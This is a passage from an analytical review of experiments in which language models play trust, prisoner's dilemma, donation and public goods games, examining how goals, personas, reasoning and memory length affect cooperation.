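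The one-shot reading is plausible, but it's better documented for o3-mini than for o1-mini. Li and colleagues print the same passage about "this one-shot game" twice, attributing it to o1-mini in the main text and to o3-mini in the appendix. Another o3-mini passage refers to a "one-shot or randomly matched setting", but none of the passages that the appendix attributes to o1-mini does. Misreading the partnership can't fully explain the difference between the models, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes made the same mistake and, in one such run, still opened with $10.

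The prompt may also encourage short-term thinking by defining the investor's "final payment" as the money kept plus the money returned, which is the result of one round. The published template does not specify that earnings add up over the ten rounds. A model that maximises its "final payment" one round at a time is arguably following the instructions.

Even so, an investor who cares only about the current round should send everything if they expect more than a third of the tripled money back, because the return arrives in the same round as the transfer. To send nothing, o1-mini must have been not only short-sighted but also expecting very little from its partner. The printed reasoning supports this, since both OpenAI models assume that the partner is also trying to maximise profit, although the prompt gives the partner no goal.

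A short-sighted investor overlooks the value of learning how the partner behaves. Suppose the partner returns either nothing or half, and the investor sends $1 in the first round as a test. If the partner returns nothing, the test costs $1. If the partner returns half, the investor gains 50 cents in that round and $5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or $45.50 in total. The test is worthwhile if the chance of meeting the better partner is above about 2%, so an investor who looked ahead would keep refusing to send money only if almost certain of being cheated.

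Rather than being short-sighted, o1-mini may have confused maximising profit with avoiding losses. Two of its printed passages justify sending nothing as a way to secure the highest guaranteed payment or to avoid any risk of ending up with less. An investor who cares only about the worst case will send nothing however many rounds the game lasts. o3-mini may have made the same mistake, since it also writes of its "guaranteed profit".

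It seems most likely that "profit-maximising" led the models to apply the textbook solution, including its assumption of a selfish partner, and that they then stuck with it because they had no record of the partner's behaviour. Li and colleagues' description fits this behaviour well enough. But the same models' success as helpful assistants shows that they could respond to a partner's record, so their failure under the profit goal isn't good evidence of a general inability to learn whom to trust.

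### What the additional tests rule out

Li and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, but few help to decide between these explanations. Asking the reasoning models to think step by step made no difference, unsurprisingly, since they already do so. Self-consistency, in which the model generates several lines of reasoning and chooses the most common answer, made no difference either. GPT-4o-mini's transfers didn't change significantly with either method, although GPT-3.5-turbo's had in earlier experiments.

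They also removed information from o1-mini's prompt, one item at a time: that the partner stays the same, the partner's average return, how many rounds are left, and the request to think about future returns. They saw no substantial change, but removing information was unlikely to have a visible effect under the profit goal, because a model that already sends nothing can't send less. A better test would add information, such as a statement that earnings accumulate, or delete the phrase "randomly matched".

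In earlier experiments with GPT models, announcing that the game might end at any point had no significant effect either. Since an open end can sustain cooperation, one might have expected a model that reasoned carefully about its partner's incentives to react. But when the partner always returns a fixed percentage, a model loses no money by ignoring how long the game might last.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of groups of self-interested agents, does include the long-term goal in its prompt. Its investment game instructs each agent to consider its reward over all remaining rounds as well as the immediate one. The same two agents never meet twice in that game, so it can't show whether this wording would have helped o1-mini.

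### Newer models

All six models are now out of date, and researchers can no longer repeat the experiment exactly. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew o1-mini from its API in October 2025 and is scheduled to withdraw o3-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on 23 October 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027. Researchers can still run the two DeepSeek models because DeepSeek published their weights.

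Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of goals with newer models. The closest later experiment is a ten-round trust game against fixed strategies in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). Affonso showed the models the full history and told them that all ten rounds were with the same player, which removes two of the ambiguities in Li and colleagues' design. But Affonso didn't test different goals at scale, so we don't know whether telling a current model to maximise profit still stops it from investing. On Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, DeepSeek's models averaged 0.41 and OpenAI's 0.40. Those averages combine different models and kinds of trust game, but they give no reason to think that the gap Li and colleagues found in early 2025 applies to the two developers' models in general.

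## Games a chatbot plays against itself as a selfish or unselfish player

An assistant goal such as "profit-maximising" sets what a model should pursue, while a persona describes what kind of player it is. Some personas, such as the 53 in Xie and colleagues' study, give little guidance on the choice at hand. Ou and colleagues (2025) gave their player much more guidance by making it selfish or unselfish, and also tested it with no persona.

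ChatGPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) were prompted through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Each chatbot played three versions of the trust game: one round, six rounds, and an open-ended game in which a die roll decided whether to stop. In theory, selfish players can keep cooperating only in the open-ended game.

For comparison, Ou and colleagues used the choices of 82 women from an experiment by Buskens, Raub and colleagues (2016). That experiment, reported in *Testosterone Administration Moderates Effect of Social Environment on Trust in Women*, studied how the hormone affects trust in different social settings. This is an unusual human baseline, and it may be slightly low because men send slightly more than women on average.

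A visitor to the websites can't set the temperature or see the company's own instructions to the chatbot. The company can also change the model without notice, and nobody can now rerun these games on the same systems.

### How selfish is a return of 17%?

In the one-round game, selfish responders returned between 0 and 17% of their total money, and unselfish responders returned between 37 and 50%. The total includes the responder's starting money as well as the tripled investment.

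Suppose both players start with $10 and the investor sends a fraction t of it. The responder then holds 10 + 30t dollars, and the investor needs 10t dollars back to break even. As a share of the responder's money, that is

t / (1 + 3t).

To leave both players with equal amounts, the responder must return exactly twice as much.

| Investor sends | Return needed to break even | Return that equalises earnings |
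|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% |

After a full transfer, an investor therefore breaks even when the responder returns 25%. A selfish responder who returns 17% gives back $6.80, so the investor loses about a third of the $10. An unselfish responder who returns 50% leaves each player with $20. Humans usually return 37% of the tripled amount, or about 28% on this scale, which falls between the two personas.

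The same 17% return would give the investor a profit after a small transfer. If the investor had sent only $2, the responder would hold $16 and return $2.72. A return share on this scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much the investor sent.

### Persona against model

Ou and colleagues estimate that the persona mattered about 2 to 2.5 times as much as the choice of chatbot. It also accounted for more of the variation than the version of the game did.

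That ratio depends heavily on the choice of personas and chatbots. "Selfish" and "unselfish" are opposites, chosen to make behaviour differ, while the three chatbots were all commercial assistants from the same few months. Milder personas or a more varied set of models would have produced a lower ratio. The result does support the narrower claim that a researcher who changes the persona between two experiments can't attribute the difference in transfers to the model.

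Even with a persona, the amount Claude sent varied with the game. As a selfish investor, it sent 20% of its money in the one-round game, 66% at the start of the six-round game and 18% at the start of the dice game. A plausible explanation for the rise from one round to six is that a selfish player might send money early to start a profitable exchange, as people often do even when they know which round is last. But a selfish investor had at least as much reason to send a lot at the start of the dice game, unless the die was likely to end the game almost at once.

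Claude may have interpreted inconsistently what selfishness requires in a repeated game, or the figures may partly reflect chance. The way Ou and colleagues ran the games may also have affected the results.

### One author for both players

The model generated the moves of both the investor and the responder in a single chat session, for several games at once. It continued one text word by word, and that text already included the responder's persona when the model chose the investor's transfer. The model then also chose the responder's return.

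A model that writes both parts decides how much money comes back, so it doesn't take the risk that a human investor does. It is more like a novelist deciding how two characters divide money. Writing several games together adds another problem, because the model can make them agree or deliberately make them differ. Claude may have put 66% between two figures near 20% to give each game its own story.

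The design matters most for the finding about reciprocity. After a 10% higher return, the women sent about 14% more in the next round, while the chatbots barely changed what they sent. Claude and Bard occasionally adjusted to the other player, but much less than people did and not consistently across settings. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have difficulty with social situations that require keeping track of a partner and responding.

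There are simpler explanations for the missing reaction to the partner. A model that writes a whole game in one go never receives news about its partner, so it has nothing to react to. The amounts also varied little from round to round, and a responder that returns nearly the same share every time produces few of the high and low returns that would reveal a reaction. ChatGPT-4 adapted to its partner and to the length of the game more consistently with a persona than without one, which suggests that the missing reaction was partly due to what the prompt asked for.

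In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters whether one model writes every part. They used GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B in 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over a chair, in which each character had a private goal. In the "script" version, one model saw both goals and wrote the entire conversation. In the "agents" version, two copies of the model took turns, each seeing only its own character's information. A third version also used two copies but let each see the other's goals and secrets.

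GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, and the scripted characters did significantly better than the separate agents. In the third version, separate agents could see each other's information. They then did about as well as the scripted characters at finding a mutual friend, so the advantage in that task came from access to both characters' information. The separate agents still did worse at bargaining, where they tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, while scripted buyers and sellers always reached a deal. Having one model write both sides seems to steer them towards agreement in a way that shared information alone does not.

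Haggling differs greatly from naming an amount in a trust game, which has no secret price to discover. A chatbot playing both sides also doesn't always produce a good outcome for both players, since Ou and colleagues' selfish responders kept most or all of the money. Even so, the comparison is reason enough to treat their games as evidence of how a chatbot predicts a game between two such people would go, rather than of how two chatbots would deal with each other.

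### The same kind of persona with a real opponent

An earlier set of experiments avoids this problem by having the model play only one side. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote 15 prompt openings in five groups. For example, a competitive opening cast the model as a "ruthless equities trader" and an altruistic one cast it as a "selfless philanthropist". The control openings cast it as a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or were left blank.

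The main game was a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player nothing. The partner was a program that followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, or play tit for tat (copy the model's previous move) after opening with either cooperation or defection. The model learned its partner's choice after every round.

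Phelps and Russell also varied the labels and order of the choices, the partner's pronoun and whether the prompt was in capitals, to keep the results from depending on trivial details. This gave 450 simulated participants and 32,400 games of the prisoner's dilemma. The same participants played a one-round dictator game.

| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
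|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is as expected from the descriptions. The altruistic players also gave away almost half in the dictator game, even though its instructions gave the object as earning money for yourself, so the personas overrode that part of the prompt.

Unlike Ou and colleagues' chatbots, these players reacted strongly to their partners. For a cooperative persona, the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were about four to six times as high with a partner who always cooperated as with one who always defected. In the control group, they were about three times as high. GPT-3.5 responded to its partner's moves despite being a weaker model than ChatGPT-4, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain ChatGPT-4's flat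 transfers. The games differ, and a reaction may be easier to detect in a choice between two options than in a choice of amount. But the most obvious difference is that Phelps and Russell's model didn't write its partner's moves.

### Ten predictions

Phelps and Russell made ten predictions before the experiment. They count three as clearly supported, four as partly supported and three as not supported.

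The clear successes were that cooperative personas cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, that they cooperated more with partners who opened by cooperating, and that cooperation was higher in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in the one-round dictator game. The last result is weaker than it sounds because it compares how often a player cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with how much money a player gave away in the dictator game. A player who always cooperates scores 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, but one who splits the money fairly in the dictator game scores only 50%, so the gap could appear even if repetition had no effect.

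The failures are more informative about how the model understood its roles. Cooperative personas did no better with a partner who opened with a defection and then copied them than with one who always defected, even though a single cooperative move would have led the copying partner to cooperate in the next round. Phelps and Russell had expected the cooperative players to give up quickly on a permanent defector, but the players were more forgiving.

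The prediction that selfish personas would hardly ever cooperate, whoever the partner was, also failed. The March and June versions cooperated more with cooperative partners than with defectors. Only the November version treated all four partners about the same.

The prediction may be wrong about what a selfish player should do, because the best strategy depends on the partner. Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, always defecting earns $22 over six rounds ($7 once, then $3 five times), while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32. Against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection is best and earns $42. A clever selfish player would therefore cooperate often with the copying partner and defect against the one who always cooperates, once it had worked out which partner it faced.

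The June version shows a trace of this, since its selfish personas cooperated significantly more with the copying partner that opened with cooperation than with the partner that always cooperated. The March and November versions showed no significant difference. Phelps and Russell wrote that selfish players would sometimes cooperate in order to exploit their partner later, but they tested the prediction that such players would cooperate as little as possible. The instruction to be selfish determines what a player should do in a single round, but it allows very different plans over several rounds, and the three versions of the model acted on it differently.

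### Twenty backstories and a talkative partner

A newer experiment reached a different conclusion about how strongly personas affect play. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play a prisoner's dilemma named after a television game show. If both players chose "split", each got 3 points. If both chose "steal", each got 1. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

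The personas were short biographies of 20 Portuguese characters, including a forgiving psychology student and a self-interested car salesman. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which had instructions on how to talk but not on how to play. The two players exchanged a remark in European Portuguese before each choice and kept the full history of a 15-round game.

Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Prosocial characters and those defined by duty cooperated most consistently. Self-interested ones stole more often but still mostly cooperated. The "analytical" group cooperated least, but it had only two characters, a detached rationalist and a gambler.

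The model seems to have mattered at least as much as the persona in these games. Microsoft's phi4 and Mistral's Ministral split in every round of most games, while Google's two Gemma models followed a wider range of strategies. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that such strong defaults make it hard to isolate the personas' effect. This is almost the reverse of what Ou and colleagues found. The personas probably explain much of the difference, because the word "selfish" tells a model how to play far more directly than a biography that mentions commissions and car sales.

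There is little evidence about individual groups. The 160 games cover each combination of 20 personas, four models and two temperature settings only once, so the analytical group's result rests on 16 games. The grouping is also debatable. Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the characters by personality, and it placed a student who trains to win and always wants to be ahead among the dutiful characters. Phelps and Russell's competitive personas had been the least cooperative.

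### What obeying a persona shows

All these results could simply reflect word associations learned from training text, such as the link between being selfish and keeping money. Phelps and Russell's prompt also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role. In a sample game from an earlier version of the study, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), the persona is someone who "values teamwork". The model justifies its first choice by citing the importance of teamwork, which mostly repeats the prompt, and soon concludes that its partner values teamwork too.

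However, a model may not act on a description even when it can tell what the description implies. Mannekote and colleagues also altered the models' rankings of which kinds of people send more, and told the models to treat the altered rankings as true while role-playing those people. Even when the new ranking stayed close to the old one, its correlation with the amounts sent was only 0.30 for the larger Llama model, 0.08 for Gemma 2 and −0.14 for the smaller Llama.

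A model's answers to a personality questionnaire may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Agreeable people tend to flatter more, and people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that both links were weak or absent in models that answered a questionnaire and then did tasks measuring these behaviours.

Following a selfish persona is therefore an ability that a model could lack, though it is easy when the description almost states which move to make. This ability matters in practice whether or not the model "is" selfish. If a company uses a chatbot to handle other people's money, one sentence in the prompt may determine whether the chatbot gives back half of what it holds or nothing.

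How a chatbot plays when told to be selfish or unselfish reveals little about its own disposition. Phelps and Russell make a related distinction between the model and the characters it can produce. They argue that no character is built in, and that experiments like theirs are mainly useful for studying the characters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 players in the control group behaved much like the cooperative players, and Phelps and Russell suggest that returning cooperation for cooperation may be the model's default. But one of the three control prompts was "You are a helpful assistant", which is itself a mild cooperative persona. In the dictator game, the control players gave 18% and the cooperative ones 38%, which also suggests a less generous default.

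Resistance to a persona would be better evidence of a disposition than obedience, since a model with an aversion to ruthless trading might refuse to play a ruthless trader. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid answer in about 14% of games with a competitive persona, 4% with a cooperative one, and 15% in the control group. Because the competitive and control rates were so close, these figures don't show a reluctance to play competitively.

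Phi4 and Ministral kept splitting under most of the backstories, which is a more promising sign. But their partner, GPT-4.1 mini, was easy to cooperate with because it rarely stole first. One of the 20 characters, Hugo Campos, retaliates when someone betrays him, and he had little chance to do so against this partner.

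## Groups of separate agents told to maximise their own reward

In the repeated games described so far, each player kept the same partner, who could return a favour or punish a betrayal. The eight models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* played in groups where no two agents met twice. An agent who helps a stranger benefits only if other strangers hear about it and help in turn, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity. Each agent is a separate copy of the model with its own memory, whereas Ou and colleagues had chatbots play themselves in a single conversation that contained both players' moves.

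### A purely selfish goal

The prompt calls each player "a self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent". It defines self-interested as "your utility function is only your own expected payoff", far-sighted as maximising "expected discounted cumulative reward" over all remaining rounds, and rational as "you always choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff". The trust game version adds that "Other agents' welfare carries no intrinsic weight" and matters only through its effect on the agent's own future rewards. Before each decision, the prompt repeats that maximising this reward is the agent's "sole objective".

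This goal is much more precise than the single word "profit-maximising", under which o1-mini refused to invest. It rules out a short-sighted reading and makes any gift that brings no future reward a mistake. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward in the agent's next round is worth 99% of the same reward now.

### When giving pays

The study's main test is the donation game. In each round one agent, the donor, either gives up 1 unit so that another agent receives 5, or does nothing. Each agent alternates between donor and recipient, with a new partner each round.

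In one version, only the recipient learns what the donor did. In the other, the recipient also writes a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all the messages, and recipients are free to lie.

In theory, selfish agents can keep giving only if the game has no known end, agents have public information about past behaviour, and the discount factor is high enough. A known last round rules out giving by the same backward induction as in the trust game. The donor never meets the same recipient again, so without public information nobody it meets later knows whether it gave. Its future income is therefore the same either way, and refusing saves it a unit.

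Public information makes a punishment possible. Suppose everyone gives to agents with a clean record and never again to an agent who has refused to help such a partner. Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit to the recipient and d the discount factor, which plays the same part here as the chance of another round did earlier. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in its next round, pays c in the one after, and so on. The total is

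−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c) / (1 − d²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing now and nothing later. Giving is at least as good if db ≥ c, or

d ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold c/b is 0.2. At the usual discount factor of d = 0.99, the formula gives a value of about 198 units for giving and zero for refusing. If d is below c/b, agents can't sustain a pattern in which everyone gives, because even the harshest punishment, never receiving anything again, is too weak to deter refusal.

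The argument also requires the messages to be informative. A recipient's own income doesn't depend on what it writes, so it has no selfish reason either to lie or to tell the truth. As in the trust game, everyone refusing also remains a possible equilibrium.

### Donations by eight models

Each group had nine agents and played 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once and for every agent to be the donor four times. In the open-ended games, the prompt said that rounds would continue indefinitely. The researchers ran each condition five times. The table gives the share of rounds in which the donor gave, and the discount factor is 0.99 unless otherwise stated.

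| Model | Open end, no messages | Open end, messages | Same, d = 0.5 | Same, d = 0.1 | Known end, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
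| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |

The study classes the last four as reasoning models. None of them ever gave without messages. With messages, all of them gave most of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always did.

Changing the discount factor, d, is a sharper test because it alters only the incentive. o4-mini fits the theory almost perfectly, with donations rising from 1% to 97% as d crosses the threshold of 0.2. GPT-4o mini gave every time at d = 0.1, where giving 1 unit now brings a future benefit worth only half a unit. It also gave 96% of the time in the game with a known end. Either it didn't work out what its goal required, or it gave out of habit despite the goal.

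(The table omits the known-end game without messages because the published figures for it look like a copying error. They give GPT-4o mini a donation rate of 23% and average earnings of 0.90 per round, about twice what that rate can produce in this game. The same figures appear for the study's prisoner's dilemma, where they do fit.)

The main runs with messages also included a hint about how to find an equilibrium, either by backward induction if the game has a known end or by checking whether a single deviation would increase the agent's reward if it doesn't. Without the hint, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still gave every time in the open-ended donation game. Weaker models depended on the hint more. Removing it cut Kimi-K2's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 14%. The researchers tested removing the hint only in open-ended games. When the end is known, advice to reason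 backwards is close to an instruction to refuse, so the last column may overstate how many models would have reached that decision on their own.

### Investors and responders

The study's trust game has the same goal and changing partners, and it triples whatever the investor sends, as usual. An investor can send any part of what it currently owns, and winnings carry over, so a group that cooperates early has more to invest later. When the game includes messages, each player writes one about the other.

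In the table, the transfer is a share of the investor's current money and the return share is a share of the tripled amount. The ± figures are standard errors over five runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Transfer, no messages | Return share, no messages | Reward per round, no messages | Transfer, messages | Return share, messages | Reward per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% ± 1 | 67% ± 3 | 3.68 | 47% ± 3 | 77% ± 5 | 4.38 |
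| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% ± 1 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% ± 3 | 27% ± 5 | 1.34 | 24% ± 8 | 30% ± 1 | 2.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 20% ± 7 | 13% ± 6 | 1.85 | 42% ± 18 | 45% ± 5 | 8.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 0 | 70% ± 19 | 47% ± 9 | 13.93 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0 | 32% ± 14 | 25% ± 11 | 2.81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 1% ± 1 | 0% | 0.06 | 15% ± 15 | 6% ± 6 | 1.07 |

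Many of the responders' zeros mean very little, because the study records a return share of 0% when a responder receives nothing and so can't return anything. Three of the four reasoning models never invested without messages, so the results don't show how their responders would have treated an investor. Such zeros may also lower o4-mini's return share with messages, which is 25%, less than the third that an investor needs to break even.

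With messages, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner sent 70% and returned 47%, both well above the usual human averages of 50% and 37%. At that return share, an investor gets back about $1.41 for each dollar sent. But the standard errors are large, and the published earnings imply that each agent played only about four rounds. Qwen3's average investment of 15% is even less reliable. It equals its standard error over five runs, most likely because one group invested about 75% and the other four invested nothing.

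Only the responders cooperated irrationally in this game, although the researchers describe chat models such as GPT-4o mini as cooperating irrationally. Without messages, a selfish responder should keep everything, but GPT-4o mini returned two thirds of the tripled money, which doubled whatever the investor had sent. An investor facing such partners should send more than the 39% that GPT-4o mini's investors sent, so they were, if anything, too cautious. Their groups earned 3.68 per agent per round, while the groups whose investors followed the selfish equilibrium earned nothing.

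Models that cooperated in the donation game did not reliably do so in the trust game. With messages, o4-mini gave 98% of the time as a donor but sent only 32% as an investor, and the figures for Kimi-K2 were 73% and zero. One likely reason is that a donor's reputation depends only on its own behaviour, whereas an investor also has to predict what a stranger will do with the money in the same round. A model's cooperation rate in one game is therefore a poor estimate of its trust in the other, even with the same goal.

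### Free-riding when the prompt states no goal

A year earlier, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. It used a public goods game in which seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, but all of them earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

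In each of the 15 rounds, the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without either option. The researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round so that no agent could build up a reputation. They ran the games between January and March 2025.

The four ordinary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave 5 or fewer. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of its contributions were 5 or fewer. o1-preview contributed 9.2 on average, and 51% of its contributions were 5 or fewer. People gave 18.3 on average in the human experiment on which the design is based.

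When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, it did not become less generous with more reasoning, which complicates the explanation that reasoning reduces cooperation. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting was a single unstable run in which 30% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning increases contributions.

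The researchers also presented the game as a narrative and varied its parameters to check that the result did not depend on the wording. The contrast between sustained cooperation and defection largely remained. However, they ran this check only on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the models with the highest and lowest contributions. The 13-token gap between them could shrink considerably without changing that contrast, so the check provides little evidence about the models in between.

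### Less cooperative, or better at following incentives?

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* offers a different explanation for such results, which is that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, so they cooperate when it benefits them and refuse otherwise. Both o4-mini's response to the discount factor and another test in the study are good evidence for this. In that test, the researchers replaced the written messages with an unexplained 0 or 1, and o4-mini's donations fell from 98% to 20%, since a signal that nobody can interpret can't protect a donor's reputation. Once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, donations rose to 99%.

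The comparison between the two groups of models is less convincing. The "Instruct" versions of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 normally answer without a long chain of thought, so counting them as reasoning models is questionable. They also behaved less consistently. Kimi-K2 gave 52% of the time at d = 0.1, where a rational agent with this goal would never give.

DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because its "Chat" and "Reasoner" versions are the same model with reasoning switched off or on. In the donation game, the two versions behaved almost identically at the usual discount factor, but at d = 0.1, switching reasoning on reduced donations from 27% to zero. In the trust game, messages raised the chat version's transfer from 20% to 42% and the reasoning version's from zero to 70%. Reasoning made this model react more strongly to incentives in both directions, as the explanation predicts.

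A simulated market in the same study gave the opposite result. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and high quality costs them one unit more whatever the buyer does. No buyer and seller meet twice. Without public reviews, a selfish seller should always supply low quality, and GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Llama did. The four models classed as reasoning models supplied high quality between 11% and 82% of the time. The highest rate came from o4-mini, which had followed its incentives closely as a donor.

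The two studies also differ in whether the prompt gave agents a goal, and neither tests the effect of this difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents none. When o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff", it had supplied that aim itself, while Llama wrote about maximising the project's earnings as well as its own payoff. In the donation and trust games, the prompt gave every model the selfish aim. The public goods game therefore shows what models pursue by default, while the donation and trust games show how well they pursue an aim they are given. A model can be excellent at following incentives and still free-ride by default, so the explanation doesn't refute the earlier finding. Running the public goods game with a stated goal, or the donation game without one, would help to separate models' default aims from their ability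 to pursue a given aim.

GPT-4o mini is the only model in both studies. It contributed about three quarters of its tokens when the prompt gave it no goal, and it kept giving under a selfish goal even when giving lost money. Together, these results are stronger evidence that it tends to give than either result alone.

### Longer records of the same partner

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer record of past play often reduced cooperation, even though it makes a partner easier to judge. Seven open models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds with the same partners. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and told the agents to maximise their total long-run payoff. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Cooperation deteriorated in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In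 the other 10, it stayed above 90% whenever the agents could see two or more rounds.

Their "trust game" differs from the usual one in that both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither chooses an amount. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. One player resembles a responder and can get 20 by defecting when the other cooperates, which leaves the other with nothing. The other player resembles an investor. If the responder cooperates, the investor gets 10 by cooperating and only 6 by defecting, so it has no incentive to cheat and only needs to decide whether to trust the responder.

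With these payoffs, the pair shares 20 points whenever the investor cooperates and 8 whenever it doesn't, whatever the responder does. The average reward per player therefore measures the investor's trust and says nothing about the responder's honesty. (A few published averages are slightly above 10, which these payoffs can't produce, so the rules in the code may have differed a little.)

When the prompt asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for a decision without written reasoning, its average reward fell from 9.74 with two visible rounds to 4.19 with 80. The stated payoffs imply that the investor went from trusting in about 96% of rounds to about 3%. Asking for written reasoning made little difference, as the average still fell from 9.78 to 4.75. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before answering in either case.

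By contrast, Llama-3.3-70B without written reasoning earned 10 points whether two or 80 past rounds were visible. With reasoning, its reward fell from 8.20 with two visible rounds to 4.66 with 80, when only 7% of its choices were cooperative. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning can make a long record more harmful, because the model uses its reasoning to list past betrayals.

That conclusion holds for Llama, but not for every model. With two visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51% of trust-game choices when it reasoned and 6% when it didn't. With ten visible rounds, Mistral-7B cooperated in 39% with reasoning and 2% without. The losses that the researchers highlight, such as 93 percentage points for Llama, are each taken from the game in which reasoning most reduced that model's cooperation.

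Llama's perfect score without reasoning may not reflect much trust either. A model that simply copied the moves in the record would keep repeating whatever both players did at the start, whether that was cooperating or defecting. Copying could also explain Gemma's near-total defection without reasoning at most record lengths. With exactly three visible rounds, however, Llama's cooperation without reasoning drops to 61% and Gemma's jumps to 52%. Both figures are close to the models' results with reasoning, so those runs may have included reasoning by mistake.

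### What in the record does the damage

A long record could harm cooperation because models handle long prompts poorly or because the record contains more betrayals. To test these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters more than its length.

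This makes the "memory curse" seem more like a lack of forgiveness than a defect of memory. Refusing to trust a partner with a long history of cheating is sensible, and the trigger strategy that sustains cooperation in theory never forgives a defection. It works in theory because nobody defects by accident. These models choose with some randomness, so an accidental defection is very likely over hundreds of rounds, and with a long record it remains visible for the next 80 rounds.

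The researchers also paired agents that could see two past rounds with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 32% of rounds with the short memory and 4% with the long one. Some of that gap may come from the role, because the short-memory agent is always player 1 in the published comparison and the two players have different payoffs. In the public goods game, where all players have the same role, a single short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent still cooperated 33 percentage points more than its two long-memory partners.

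Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game that focused on long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in the trust game, which it hadn't seen in training, rose from 35% to 100%. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to think ahead or to end such discussions by cooperating.

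### Before and after post-training

Most of the models in these experiments had gone through post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training contributes to the problem. They compared three versions of small open models from seven families, with about 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with access to either the last two rounds or the last 40.

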